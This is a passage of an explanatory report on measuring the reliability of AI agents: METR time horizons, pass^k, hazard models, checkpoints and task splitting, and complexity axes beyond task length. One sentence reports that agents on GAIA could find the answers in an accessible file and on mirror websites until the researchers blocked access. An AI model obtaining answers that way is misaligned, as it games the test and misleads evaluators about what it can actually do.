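METR then tested the curves on tasks not used to fit them, leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time. The version with a shared slope predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian got much the same result, with the shared slope beating METR's original formula on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. If all models have the same slope, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is the same for every model, and so is the ratio of the 99% horizon to the 50% horizon. METR has too little data to show that one agent is more consistent than another with the same 50% horizon.

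About an hour looks like a defensible central estimate of Opus 4.6's 80% horizon on METR's kind of task. Errors in the human times flatten the fitted curve and lower the 80% horizon. After a rough correction for those errors, five of METR's fits put the horizon between 1 hour 14 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes, or between 1 hour 1 minute and 1 hour 11 minutes without the public tasks. The interval from the choice of tasks is much wider than these differences between fits.

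### Why METR does not publish a 99% horizon

METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% but no higher. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. The shallow curve gives 21 seconds, for example, and METR's only tasks of that length are its single-step ones. An agent's record on those is weak evidence of how well it would migrate a database.

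Faulty tasks also matter much more at this level. If 2% of the tasks are broken or unfairly scored, a perfect agent gets 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every model is zero. METR says a suite would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% mislabelled. Covering lengths from one minute to 17 hours would take ten bands, each spanning a doubling of task length, and therefore about 3,000 tasks, compared with 228 in version 1.1.

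The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. That may well be right, but calculating a task-length limit from a growth rate also requires a starting value.

### Two meanings of an 80% success rate

An agent with an 80% horizon of one hour might succeed on 80% of its attempts at every one-hour task, or it might succeed every time on 80% of one-hour tasks and fail every time on the rest. These cases require different precautions, but running each task only once can't distinguish them.

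If the agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, a second attempt raises the chance of at least one success to 96%, which helps as long as someone can tell which attempt worked. If the agent instead always fails on certain tasks, retrying them is useless, but a single trial is enough to show whether the billing migration is one of them.

Real agents are somewhere in between. GPT-5, for example, had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and either always succeeded or always failed on the rest. A manager told only that it succeeds half the time would underestimate how reliably it can repeat a job it has done, and overestimate how much retrying would help with a job it has failed.

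### Requiring several successes in a row

Researchers measure this kind of repeatability with pass^k, the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed. It differs from the more common pass@k, the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual way to estimate pass^k for one task from n runs with c successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

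Suppose an agent completes a trial migration in six runs out of eight. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4, the estimated chance that four runs all succeed, is 15/70, or 21%. But pass@4, the estimated chance that at least one of four runs succeeds, is 100%, because only two runs failed and any four must include a success. Reporting only pass@4 would therefore make the agent look perfectly reliable.

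The estimate is valid only if earlier runs don't affect later ones, so the company would have to restore its test database before each run.

For a set of tasks, pass^k is the average of each task's pass^k, and it depends heavily on how much the tasks differ in their chance of success. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) shows that pass^k is at least as large as the average single-run success rate raised to the power k. The two are equal when every task has the same chance of success, so a gap between them reveals differences between tasks that the average success rate hides.

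*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that the researchers who introduced pass^k in 2024 tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single runs, but it succeeded on all eight runs of a task only 25% of the time. If every task had carried the same 61% chance of success, it would have succeeded eight times in a row about 2% of the time. GPT-4o could therefore do a fair number of the tasks almost every time, but its single-run score greatly overstated its reliability.

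The same test applies to time horizons. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an October 2026 preprint by Merlet Echavarría that used METR's data to find the task length at which four runs in a row succeed half the time. On average across the models, the ordinary 50% horizon was 2.33 times that length on the original suite and 2.39 times that length on version 1.1. At either ratio, a 12-hour horizon would shrink to about five hours.

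If all tasks of the same length were equally difficult and β were 1, the horizon would shrink by a factor of 5.3. If the agent always passed or always failed each task, it would not shrink. The measured factor is consistent with a mixture of these two cases, as are GPT-5's results. The shortened horizon still marks a 50% success rate, so a company that needs the same migration of that length done for four regional offices would have only an even chance of getting all four right.

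Runs may also agree for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a server fault that affects every run launched the same evening. This makes pass^k look better than it is. Zhao found no clear sign of such agreement in METR's data, but the test would usually have missed a small effect.

Most published scores can't be used for these calculations. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which used ten runs on each of 500 tasks, notes that many studies report only the single-run success rate and too often estimate it from one run. Repeating runs takes far less work than building new tasks, so developers have little excuse for omitting pass^k.

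### Differences between tasks of equal length

Moss's reanalysis of METR's data, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, distinguishes two kinds of 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length.

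The two horizons coincide at 50% but differ at higher success rates, because a rate near 100% can fall much further than it can rise. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of success on an average one-hour task. On the logistic scale, its chance might be 99.7% on an easier task, and would then be 50% on one that is harder by the same amount. The average of the three is only 82%. If the agent starts at 50%, the same steps take it to 95% and 5%, so the average stays at 50%.

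In Moss's model, typical horizons at an 80% success rate were about ten times as long as marginal ones. The gap was larger for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a typical horizon of about 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes. METR's estimate was about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long.

Thomas Kwa and Alex Barry, who both work on METR's horizons, rebutted that conclusion in the comments under the post. They pointed out that METR fits its curve to all tasks of each length, including the unusually hard ones, so its result should be closer to the marginal horizon. Moss conceded that METR's method does not give the typical horizon. Barry's own model, which also used the marginal definition, produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss's were shorter than METR's. Barry suspected that Moss's model had counted errors in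 guessed task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

The distinction holds even if the size of the gap is uncertain. A manager who assigns jobs as they arrive needs the marginal horizon, because some jobs will be much harder than their length suggests. Using the typical horizon would be reasonable only if someone could identify the hard ones beforehand and hold them back.

### How many runs a 99% claim needs

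A developer could avoid fitting curves by testing an agent many times at the task length intended for the envelope. If the agent's true success rate is p, the chance of n independent successes in a row is p^n. To claim a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence, the developer needs enough consecutive successes that an agent with a 99% success rate would achieve them less than 5% of the time. That takes 299 successes without a failure, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05.

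| Success rate to support with 95% confidence | Runs needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 98% | 149 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Supporting a claim of 99% takes 299 runs with no failures, or 473 with one. An agent also has to fail much less often than the claim allows to have a good chance of passing. One that succeeds 99.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 74% chance.

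The computing is manageable, since METR already makes about 1,000 runs for each model it tests. Getting independent results is harder. Repeated runs of a task often give the same result, so 299 runs of one migration support a claim about that migration but provide very little evidence about others. A claim about database migrations in general needs close to 299 different migrations, drawn from the kind customers will request. METR asks for a similar number, 300 tasks per band.

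A narrow envelope is easier to test thoroughly than a broad one. A company that migrates billing records from one old system to one new system could generate several hundred test databases with different formats and faults. Testing "all office work of up to four hours" as thoroughly would require an enormous set of tasks.

### Printing the lower bound

An estimated horizon comes with an interval, and the lower end is the safer limit to document. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the lower end of its interval was 1 hour 49 minutes. Kwa, who wrote METR's January 2026 note, had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. If a developer gave 4 hours 49 minutes as the limit, there would be a substantial chance that the agent's success rate at that length was below 50%. Using the lower end may keep people from delegating some work the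 agent could do, but it makes them less likely to trust the agent with jobs it will fail.

The bound must apply to the success rate in the claim. The 1 hour 49 minutes is a cautious estimate of the task length at which Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time, so it is still not a suitable limit for unsupervised work. A developer could use METR's bootstrap to get the right bound by calculating t(p) from each refitted curve and reporting the task length that 95% of the results exceed.

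Publishing a lower bound also gives developers a reason to test better. When METR moved to the larger version 1.1 suite, its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by only about a tenth, but the lower end of the interval rose by more than half, to 2 hours 50 minutes. A developer that published lower bounds could widen its envelope by adding tasks, without changing the model.

The bootstrap accounts only for random variation in which tasks and runs were sampled. It leaves out errors in the human times and the choice of curve. The choice of curve alone changed the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of two. A cautious developer would calculate the bound with several reasonable curves and report the shortest. The reported limit would then have a margin that reflects known errors, much as the gap between an aircraft's cruising and dive speeds allows for gusts and faulty instruments.

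### Reliability beyond the success rate

A success rate leaves out a good deal of what engineers mean by reliability. Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing to define twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, in the kinds of action taken, in the order of the actions and in cost |
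| Robustness | How well success holds up under tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures, plus a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how much harm the violations do |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 airline tasks after other researchers found errors in them. Each agent did every task five times. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and asked the agents to rate their own confidence.

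Accuracy rose quickly over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Most agents handled failing tools well, but many still did worse when the instructions were rephrased. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs.

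The main result held up after two corrections described in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. An error in the February 2026 preprint had set the consistency score to zero for every task on which the runs did not all agree. The team also found that agents could find GAIA's answers in an accessible file and on websites that hosted copies, and it blocked access to both.

The consistency score for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 whether the agent always succeeds or always fails. On the tracker, the agent with the lowest accuracy, 17%, scores 0.80 for consistency of outcome, while one with 50% accuracy scores 0.55. A buyer who looked only at consistency would prefer an agent that fails most of its tasks. The overall score can therefore grow slowly while the number of tasks that agents do correctly every time rises a lot, and pass^k is the better guide for an operating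 limit.

Five runs per task are also too few to show that a model has a high success rate on any single task. Even if all five runs succeed, we can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above about 55%.

The predictability metrics affect the size of the margin most directly. If an agent's confidence reliably showed which jobs it was likely to have got wrong, the company could let it attempt longer tasks and have people check only those jobs. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' average confidence has moved noticeably closer to their actual success rate. Their ability to distinguish successes from failures has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has hardly changed, and in some of the newest models it has worsened. On open-ended work, the billing manager can't yet rely on the agent's confidence to identify the migrations that need checking.

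## How errors build up within a long task

A success curve shows how often an agent fails on tasks of each length, but not when in a task it fails. The timing matters for an operating envelope because a company can split a long job into shorter ones. If the agent is equally likely to make an error in every hour of the billing migration, checking and correcting its work every few hours should increase the length of job it can do reliably. If a long job is harder from the start, assigning smaller jobs may help even without checks.

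### A constant chance of failure

The simplest account gives the agent a fixed chance of failing in each unit of work. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next stretch, given no failure so far, the hazard. Radioactive atoms have a constant hazard and therefore a half-life. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents have one too, measured in human working time. An agent's 50% time horizon is then its half-life, h, and its chance of success on a task of length t is:

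p = (1/2)^(t/h)

An agent with a 12-hour half-life would complete a quarter of 24-hour tasks, since 24 hours is two half-lives. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the half-life (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), which is 3 hours 52 minutes for this agent. Its 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the half-life, or about 10 minutes.

A constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failure per unit of task length, would make sense if a task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the task. It would also suggest that agents rarely recover from mistakes. Ord found that exponential curves, which have one parameter, fit METR's original data about as well as METR's own two-parameter formula, but he did not test this formally. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 0.25 times its 50% horizon, fairly close to the 0.32 that a constant hazard predicts.

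People's success rate fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, not the predicted 0.4%. (Ord's prediction of 6.25% comes from halving the success rate with each doubling of length instead of squaring it.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, or that pooling people of different ability had distorted the curve.

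### A hazard that seems to decline

Ord gave up the constant hazard in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another researcher fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. A Weibull curve has a second parameter, here written κ (kappa), that lets the hazard change during a task:

p = (1/2)^((t/h)^κ)

The hazard is constant when κ is 1, falls as the task goes on when κ is below 1, and rises when κ is above 1. The fitted values were below 1 for every model and mostly around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout, but much the same κ. For a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the three values give these results:

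| | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Typical agent fit (κ = 0.6) | Human fit (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 94% | 86% | 76% |
| Success on 24-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success on 48-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 37 seconds | half a second |

A lower κ raises the chance of success on tasks longer than the horizon and reduces it on shorter ones, so a declining hazard is a disadvantage for anyone who needs 99% reliability. The Weibull curve fits METR's data about as well as METR's formula does, but in one example Ord gives, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible a priori, but thinks nobody knows which is right.

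### How a mixture of tasks imitates a declining hazard

The fits may not describe what happens inside a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on hard tasks and 100 hours on easy ones, with a constant hazard on each task. If half of all tasks are hard, the agent fails in 25% of runs in the first hour, 17% of the remaining runs in the second, and less than 1% of those remaining in the eleventh. The overall hazard appears to fall because nearly all the runs on hard tasks have failed by then, leaving almost only runs on easy tasks.

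Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In November 2026, Zhao proved that if the slope β of METR's success curve is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly the same curve, and so can a mixture of tasks whose hazards all rise. More generally, within a standard model in which tasks differ in difficulty, any κ at or above β is compatible with the curve. Measuring the curve more precisely would not narrow this range of κ.

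A curve has this problem if its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, because β is then at most 1. Both curves above for Claude Opus 4.6 meet that condition. Their 80% horizons are 1.2 and 2 hours, and their 50% horizons are 12 and 9 hours respectively, so they are compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard. A Weibull fit of 0.6 likewise shows only that κ is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks that all had a constant hazard but varied in difficulty, the Weibull fit was 0.53.

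### What repeated runs and checkpoints add

Running each task more than once helps separate the two explanations, because repeated runs share the task's difficulty. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task expose the agent to the same total hazard as one run of an equally difficult two-hour task, so the chance that both runs succeed should equal the single-run success rate at two hours. If the hazard falls during a task, that chance should equal the single-run rate at a length above two hours. If the hazard rises, the matching length should be below two hours.

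By this test, METR's data show no sign of a declining hazard. The horizon for four successes in a row is shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4, which corresponds to a κ of about 1.6 in Zhao's model. Zhao analyzed up to 33 AI models, and none of the main confidence intervals lay entirely within the range for a declining hazard. The evidence for a rising hazard was less consistent. On the original suite, the intervals for all five of the strongest models indicated a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs started at different times. But on version 1.1, when Zhao kept only tasks that people had actually timed, the intervals for all ten of the strongest models included a constant hazard.

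These results also depend on the strong assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. A ten-hour migration may have a longer specification and more tables, any of which could cause errors in the first ten minutes. Final results can't test this assumption because they don't show when a run went wrong. To test it, evaluators need to use tasks of different lengths that begin with the same steps, and record whether each run is still correct at a fixed point, called a checkpoint.

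### Four experiments on shared steps

Zhao built such a test from simple arithmetic. The model gets a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step it multiplies the current number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other. Every value is a single digit, so a program can check every step. The 24-step version of a problem is the first half of the 48-step version. Zhao registered the plans for four experiments in advance, used 100 new problems in each, and ran every problem eight times at each length. Three experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and the fourth used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b.

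| Experiment | Steps requested | Drop in accuracy on the shared steps, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 15.5 (10.7–20.1) |
| Replication, Qwen3-8B, original sampling settings | 24 or 48 | 14.0 (9.8–18.4) |
| Replication, Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | 24 or 48 | 12.8 (8.3–17.6) |
| Search for the cause, Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 9.5 (5.1–14.1) |
| Second model, gpt-oss-20b | 48 or 96 | 31.5 (26.0–36.7) |

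In the pilot, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. The start of a long task was harder than a short task every time the two were compared.

The third experiment separated the effect of longer lists from the effect of asking for more results. Giving Qwen3-8B lists of 48 entries instead of 24, while still asking for only 24 results, lowered its score by 11.5 points. Asking for 48 results instead of 24 from the same long lists made little difference. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt, far less text than usually causes trouble. For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists accounted for about half of the drop, and asking for more results also clearly lowered the score.

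The hazard also rose within runs, at least on some problems. If the hazard were constant or falling, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, it was about 50 percentage points below that square. But when Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct value, its error rate returned to that of a short task.

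These are small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the sizes of the effects don't carry over to a strong agent migrating a database. A developer could still use the same design by giving an agent ten billing tables to migrate, once by themselves and once as the first ten of eighty, and comparing the results on those ten.

### Testing the geometric law on agents

If the hazard is constant per step instead of per hour, success declines geometrically with the number of steps. When each step succeeds with probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H. Mittal (2026) reports in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that agents' success on long tasks declines this way. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models on four kinds of artificial task: tracking account balances, following a variable through reassignments, applying edits to a string, and using a tool to follow a hidden chain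 from one node to the next. A geometric curve fit the results better than either a sudden threshold or a straight line in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

Mittal puts the average per-step reliability at 0.61 and projects success rates of 42% for 8-step tasks, 30% for 30-step tasks and 24% for 100-step tasks. These projections do not follow from the law, under which an agent with 0.61 reliability per step would complete an 8-step task only 2% of the time and a 100-step task almost never. A 42% success rate over 8 steps requires a reliability of about 0.90 per step, and 24% over 100 steps requires about 0.986. Averaging the projections of strong and weak models could produce numbers like these, because the strong models keep the average up on long tasks. In that case, 0.61 does not describe any particular agent and is unsuitable for setting a limit.

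The tool-use results do not look geometric either. Under a geometric law, doubling the number of steps should square the success rate, so Qwen2.5-72B, which succeeded 87% of the time at 8 steps, should have succeeded 76% of the time at 16, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, where the law predicts 45%. Mittal also found that average per-step accuracy dropped from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, which contradicts a constant r. The law did better than a threshold and a straight line, but this is weak support because the study did not compare it with a curve whose hazard could change. Most of the models are also old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the rates are a poor guide to agents in late 2026.

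Other results fall both below and above the law's predictions. In *Beyond pass@1*, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76% of short tasks. At that rate, the law predicts 33% success on tasks four times as long, but the model achieved 22%. The average over all ten models in that study fell from 76% on short tasks to 51% on long ones, then levelled off at 52% on very long ones, where the law predicts a further decline.

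### Where errors enter and why they persist

Step-by-step records suggest that an agent is more likely to make a mistake if it has already made one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. People marked the first mistake in each run. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5% and 58%. Part of this difference may again come from mixing easy and hard tasks, since wrong steps cluster in runs of hard tasks. Zhao's experiments avoid that problem by comparing each task with itself.

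Agents completed the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because a failing test exposes a programming error even when the agent has missed it, while a desktop or terminal often gives no such signal. The billing migration could resemble either kind of task, depending on whether the company supplies tests that compare the old records with the new.

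*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces 95 failed runs to the earliest error that led to the failure. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. Most of these errors were bad decisions or invented facts, and they usually corrupted a plan or a belief about the task. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and sometimes before the error occurred. In nearly nine out of ten of those runs, no agent acted on that evidence. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it.

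Claude did the annotation, and the study reports no comparison with human annotators following the same protocol. In 59% of the runs that both Claude and people had annotated, Claude's starting point was within one step of the human one. The early median is also weaker evidence than it looks that the risk of a fault falls as a run goes on. Even if every step were equally risky, the first fault in a failed run would tend to fall in the first half, because a run that has already gone wrong can't have its first fault later.

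A toy model in the same paper's appendix shows how much recovery matters. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. With no recovery, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of repairing an error, about 60% do. Errors enter at the same rate in both cases, so a single per-step reliability figure would not show the difference.

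### Splitting a long task into checked parts

Suppose the billing migration is a 24-hour job, the agent's 50% horizon is 12 hours, and the company can divide the work into eight three-hour parts. The benefit depends on how the hazard behaves within a task:

| Hazard within a task | One 24-hour run | Eight parts, no checks | Eight parts, each checked and retried once if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (κ = 0.6) | 35% | 9% | 57% |
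| Constant (κ = 1) | 25% | 25% | 81% |
| Rising (κ = 1.6) | 12% | 55% | 96% |

If the hazard is constant, splitting a task helps only when the parts are checked and failed parts are retried. If the hazard falls as the task goes on, splitting without checks does harm because each new part restarts the agent in its riskiest phase. If the hazard rises, fresh starts help even without checks, as they did when Zhao restarted the arithmetic from a correct value.

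The last column is optimistic because it assumes that the check catches every failure, that each part is no harder than an ordinary three-hour task, and that retries are independent, although repeated runs of the same task usually have the same outcome.

Splitting can work extraordinarily well under the right conditions. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks and just over a million moves. Each model call made one move, seeing only what that move required. The system kept sampling answers until one led every other by a set number of votes, and it discarded answers with warning signs such as bad formatting. If a single answer is right with probability p and has one rival, the probability that the right answer wins by m votes is:

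p^m / (p^m + (1 − p)^m)

Without voting, a model that is 99% accurate on each move has less than a one-half chance of a perfect run after 69 moves. With a lead of three votes, the formula gives a 34% chance of a million perfect moves, and a lead of four votes raises that chance to 99%.

### When splitting fails

Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied the same approach, voting on single steps, to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones, so extra votes only confirmed the wrong move. The approach failed on a puzzle of 195 moves, although it had handled a million in the other puzzle. Each call included only the current position, so the model could not detect an earlier wrong move in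 a later call.

Pushkin and Abbé did better by having the model look eight moves ahead when its votes disagreed, which gave it a chance to notice contradictions. This raised o4-mini's success rate on the 195-move puzzle to 76%. Mittal likewise found that shortening the history agents could see made their success fall faster as tasks got longer. The smallest parts are therefore not always the best. For example, an agent migrating invoices needs to know how it converted the customer accounts those invoices refer to.

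The check can also do damage. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the reliability of a step after an imperfect check:

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

- p is the chance that the step is right before the check.
- c is the chance that the check flags a real error, and r is the chance that the agent then repairs it.
- f is the chance of a false alarm on a correct step, and b is the chance that the resulting "correction" breaks it.

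Suppose a check catches half of all errors, and the agent repairs 80% of those. The check also wrongly flags 10% of correct steps, and the agent breaks 10% of those when it tries to fix them. For an agent that is right on 95% of steps, the check raises the success rate on a ten-step task from 60% to 67%. For an agent that is right on 99% of steps, it lowers the rate from 90% to 85%, because there are few errors to catch and many correct steps to spoil. A company that upgrades its agent should therefore retest its old checks.

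General-purpose models are still poor at finding the step that needs correcting. Rahman and colleagues tested six as judges, and the best found the first mistake in 27% of failed software-engineering runs and 32% of failed computer-use runs. A small model trained for the job did better. Using it to choose among several complete runs raised success on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 82% to 90%. This method is practical when each run can use a copy of a database, but not when each run sends customers real invoices.

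Returning an agent to a saved checkpoint fixes only some failures. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

If a developer's envelope relies on splitting tasks, it has to state the maximum length of a part, what each check verifies, and how often the check misses errors or raises false alarms. The developer also has to test complete jobs, because a migration can be unreliable even when each of its eight parts is reliable. For the billing records, software could compare the number of invoices and the total owed in the old and new databases after each part. That would catch lost or duplicated records, but all eight parts would still pass if the plan had the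 refund rule wrong in a way that left the totals unchanged.

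## Complexity that task length does not capture

An unwritten refund rule could cause an agent to fail the eight-hour billing migration, but the same agent could reliably do another eight-hour job with no such hidden requirement. METR's data contain many contrasts of this kind. For example, GPT-5 always completed some tasks and never completed others of similar length. The success curve does not show these differences because it assigns the same chance of success to tasks of equal length.

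Task length would be enough for an envelope if it were what statisticians call sufficient:

difficulty = f(human working time) + random error

Under this equation, nothing about a task except its length helps predict whether an agent will complete it. An agent would be as likely to complete a vague two-hour task as a clear one, so evaluators could test agents on whichever two-hour tasks were convenient. If the equation is wrong, a suite of mostly clear tasks overstates how well agents do ordinary work of the same length. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out in April 2026 that METR's tasks, like those in most AI benchmarks, are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify.

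An alternative is to record a portfolio of features for each task and find out which of them predict success. Six features are candidates for further axes:

| Axis | What varies | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Messiness | How far the task has the untidy features of real work | Count how many listed features apply |
| Ease of checking | How cheaply someone can tell whether the result is right | Ask whether the agent can see its exact score, a rough proxy or nothing before it submits |
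| Judgement | How much the agent has to decide without fast feedback | Have experts rate the results against a set standard |
| Dependent steps | How many steps need the result of an earlier one | Count the tool calls in a correct solution |
| Context | How much information the agent has to keep in view | Ask whether experts could take over from one another every tenth of the way without losing time |
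| Novelty | How far the task is from anything the model has learned | Ask whether known approaches are enough to solve it |

### Messiness

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 messiness factors, such as whether the agent can make an irreversible mistake and whether the work uses up a limited resource. They chose factors that they expected to distinguish real work from their test tasks and to affect how well agents perform. A task's messiness score is the number of factors that apply to it.

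The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than task length alone predicted. The tasks averaged about 3 points out of 16, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score at least 9, so the ratings are little help with very messy work.

Agents were improving at a similar pace on the messier and the cleaner tasks, but Witkin stresses in *Against the METR graph* that no model's success rate passed 30% on the messier half. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones in that comparison. Still, an envelope depends more on the success rate than on how fast it is improving. If agents improve equally fast on both kinds of task but start lower on messy ones, the limit for messy tasks has to stay shorter.

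The score also does not show which factors apply. The billing manager can remove the risk of an irreversible mistake by having the agent work on a copy of the database, but this would not clarify an unclear goal. A list of the factors would be more useful to the manager than their total.

### Ease of checking

Easy checking raises the success rate because an agent that can run a test after each change can correct its own mistakes. It also reduces the harm from the remaining failures, because a company that can test the finished work can reject it if it is bad.

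Agents do extremely well on some very long tasks with clear specifications. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch AI, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the source code. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents could complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks, but they were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or modelling an adversary.

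METR has suggested that agents do well on MirrorCode because the specification is precise and checkable, because developers already train models on similar tasks, or both. These explanations are hard to separate because models tend to get the most practice on checkable work. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, works best where software can grade the results.

Progress may be uneven for the same reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster improvement on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR (2026) likewise limited its claim to "verifiable tasks" when it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1. A developer that lengthens its limit for checkable work after such a release has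 no grounds to lengthen the limit for other work by the same factor.

### Judgement without fast feedback

Some work has no test that an agent could run. A researcher who picks a project's direction may find out only months later whether it was a good one. Kinniment and colleagues included such tasks in METR's November 2026 update, alongside the longer software tasks.

In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were nonetheless rated "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. A design could apparently come close to METR's bar, or just clear it, and still not be one METR would use.

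In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In September, METR (2026) had already included a similar test, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, among its five tests of Opus 5.5. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on the checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

In its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. On a separate, open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. No failing test would have revealed these mistakes, because deciding what to test was part of the task.

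These results don't yet support a limit in hours. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR has only a few judgement tasks, which makes progress on them hard to predict. Scoring is also slow because experts must rate each new model's work, and they may disagree about how good it must be to pass. A developer could at least publish the ratings and how often the raters agreed.

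### Steps, context and novelty

Tasks of equal length can differ widely in how many dependent steps they involve, and so in how many chances there are for an error to enter and spread. Eight hours of work might consist of a few long calculations or several hundred small edits that each build on earlier ones.

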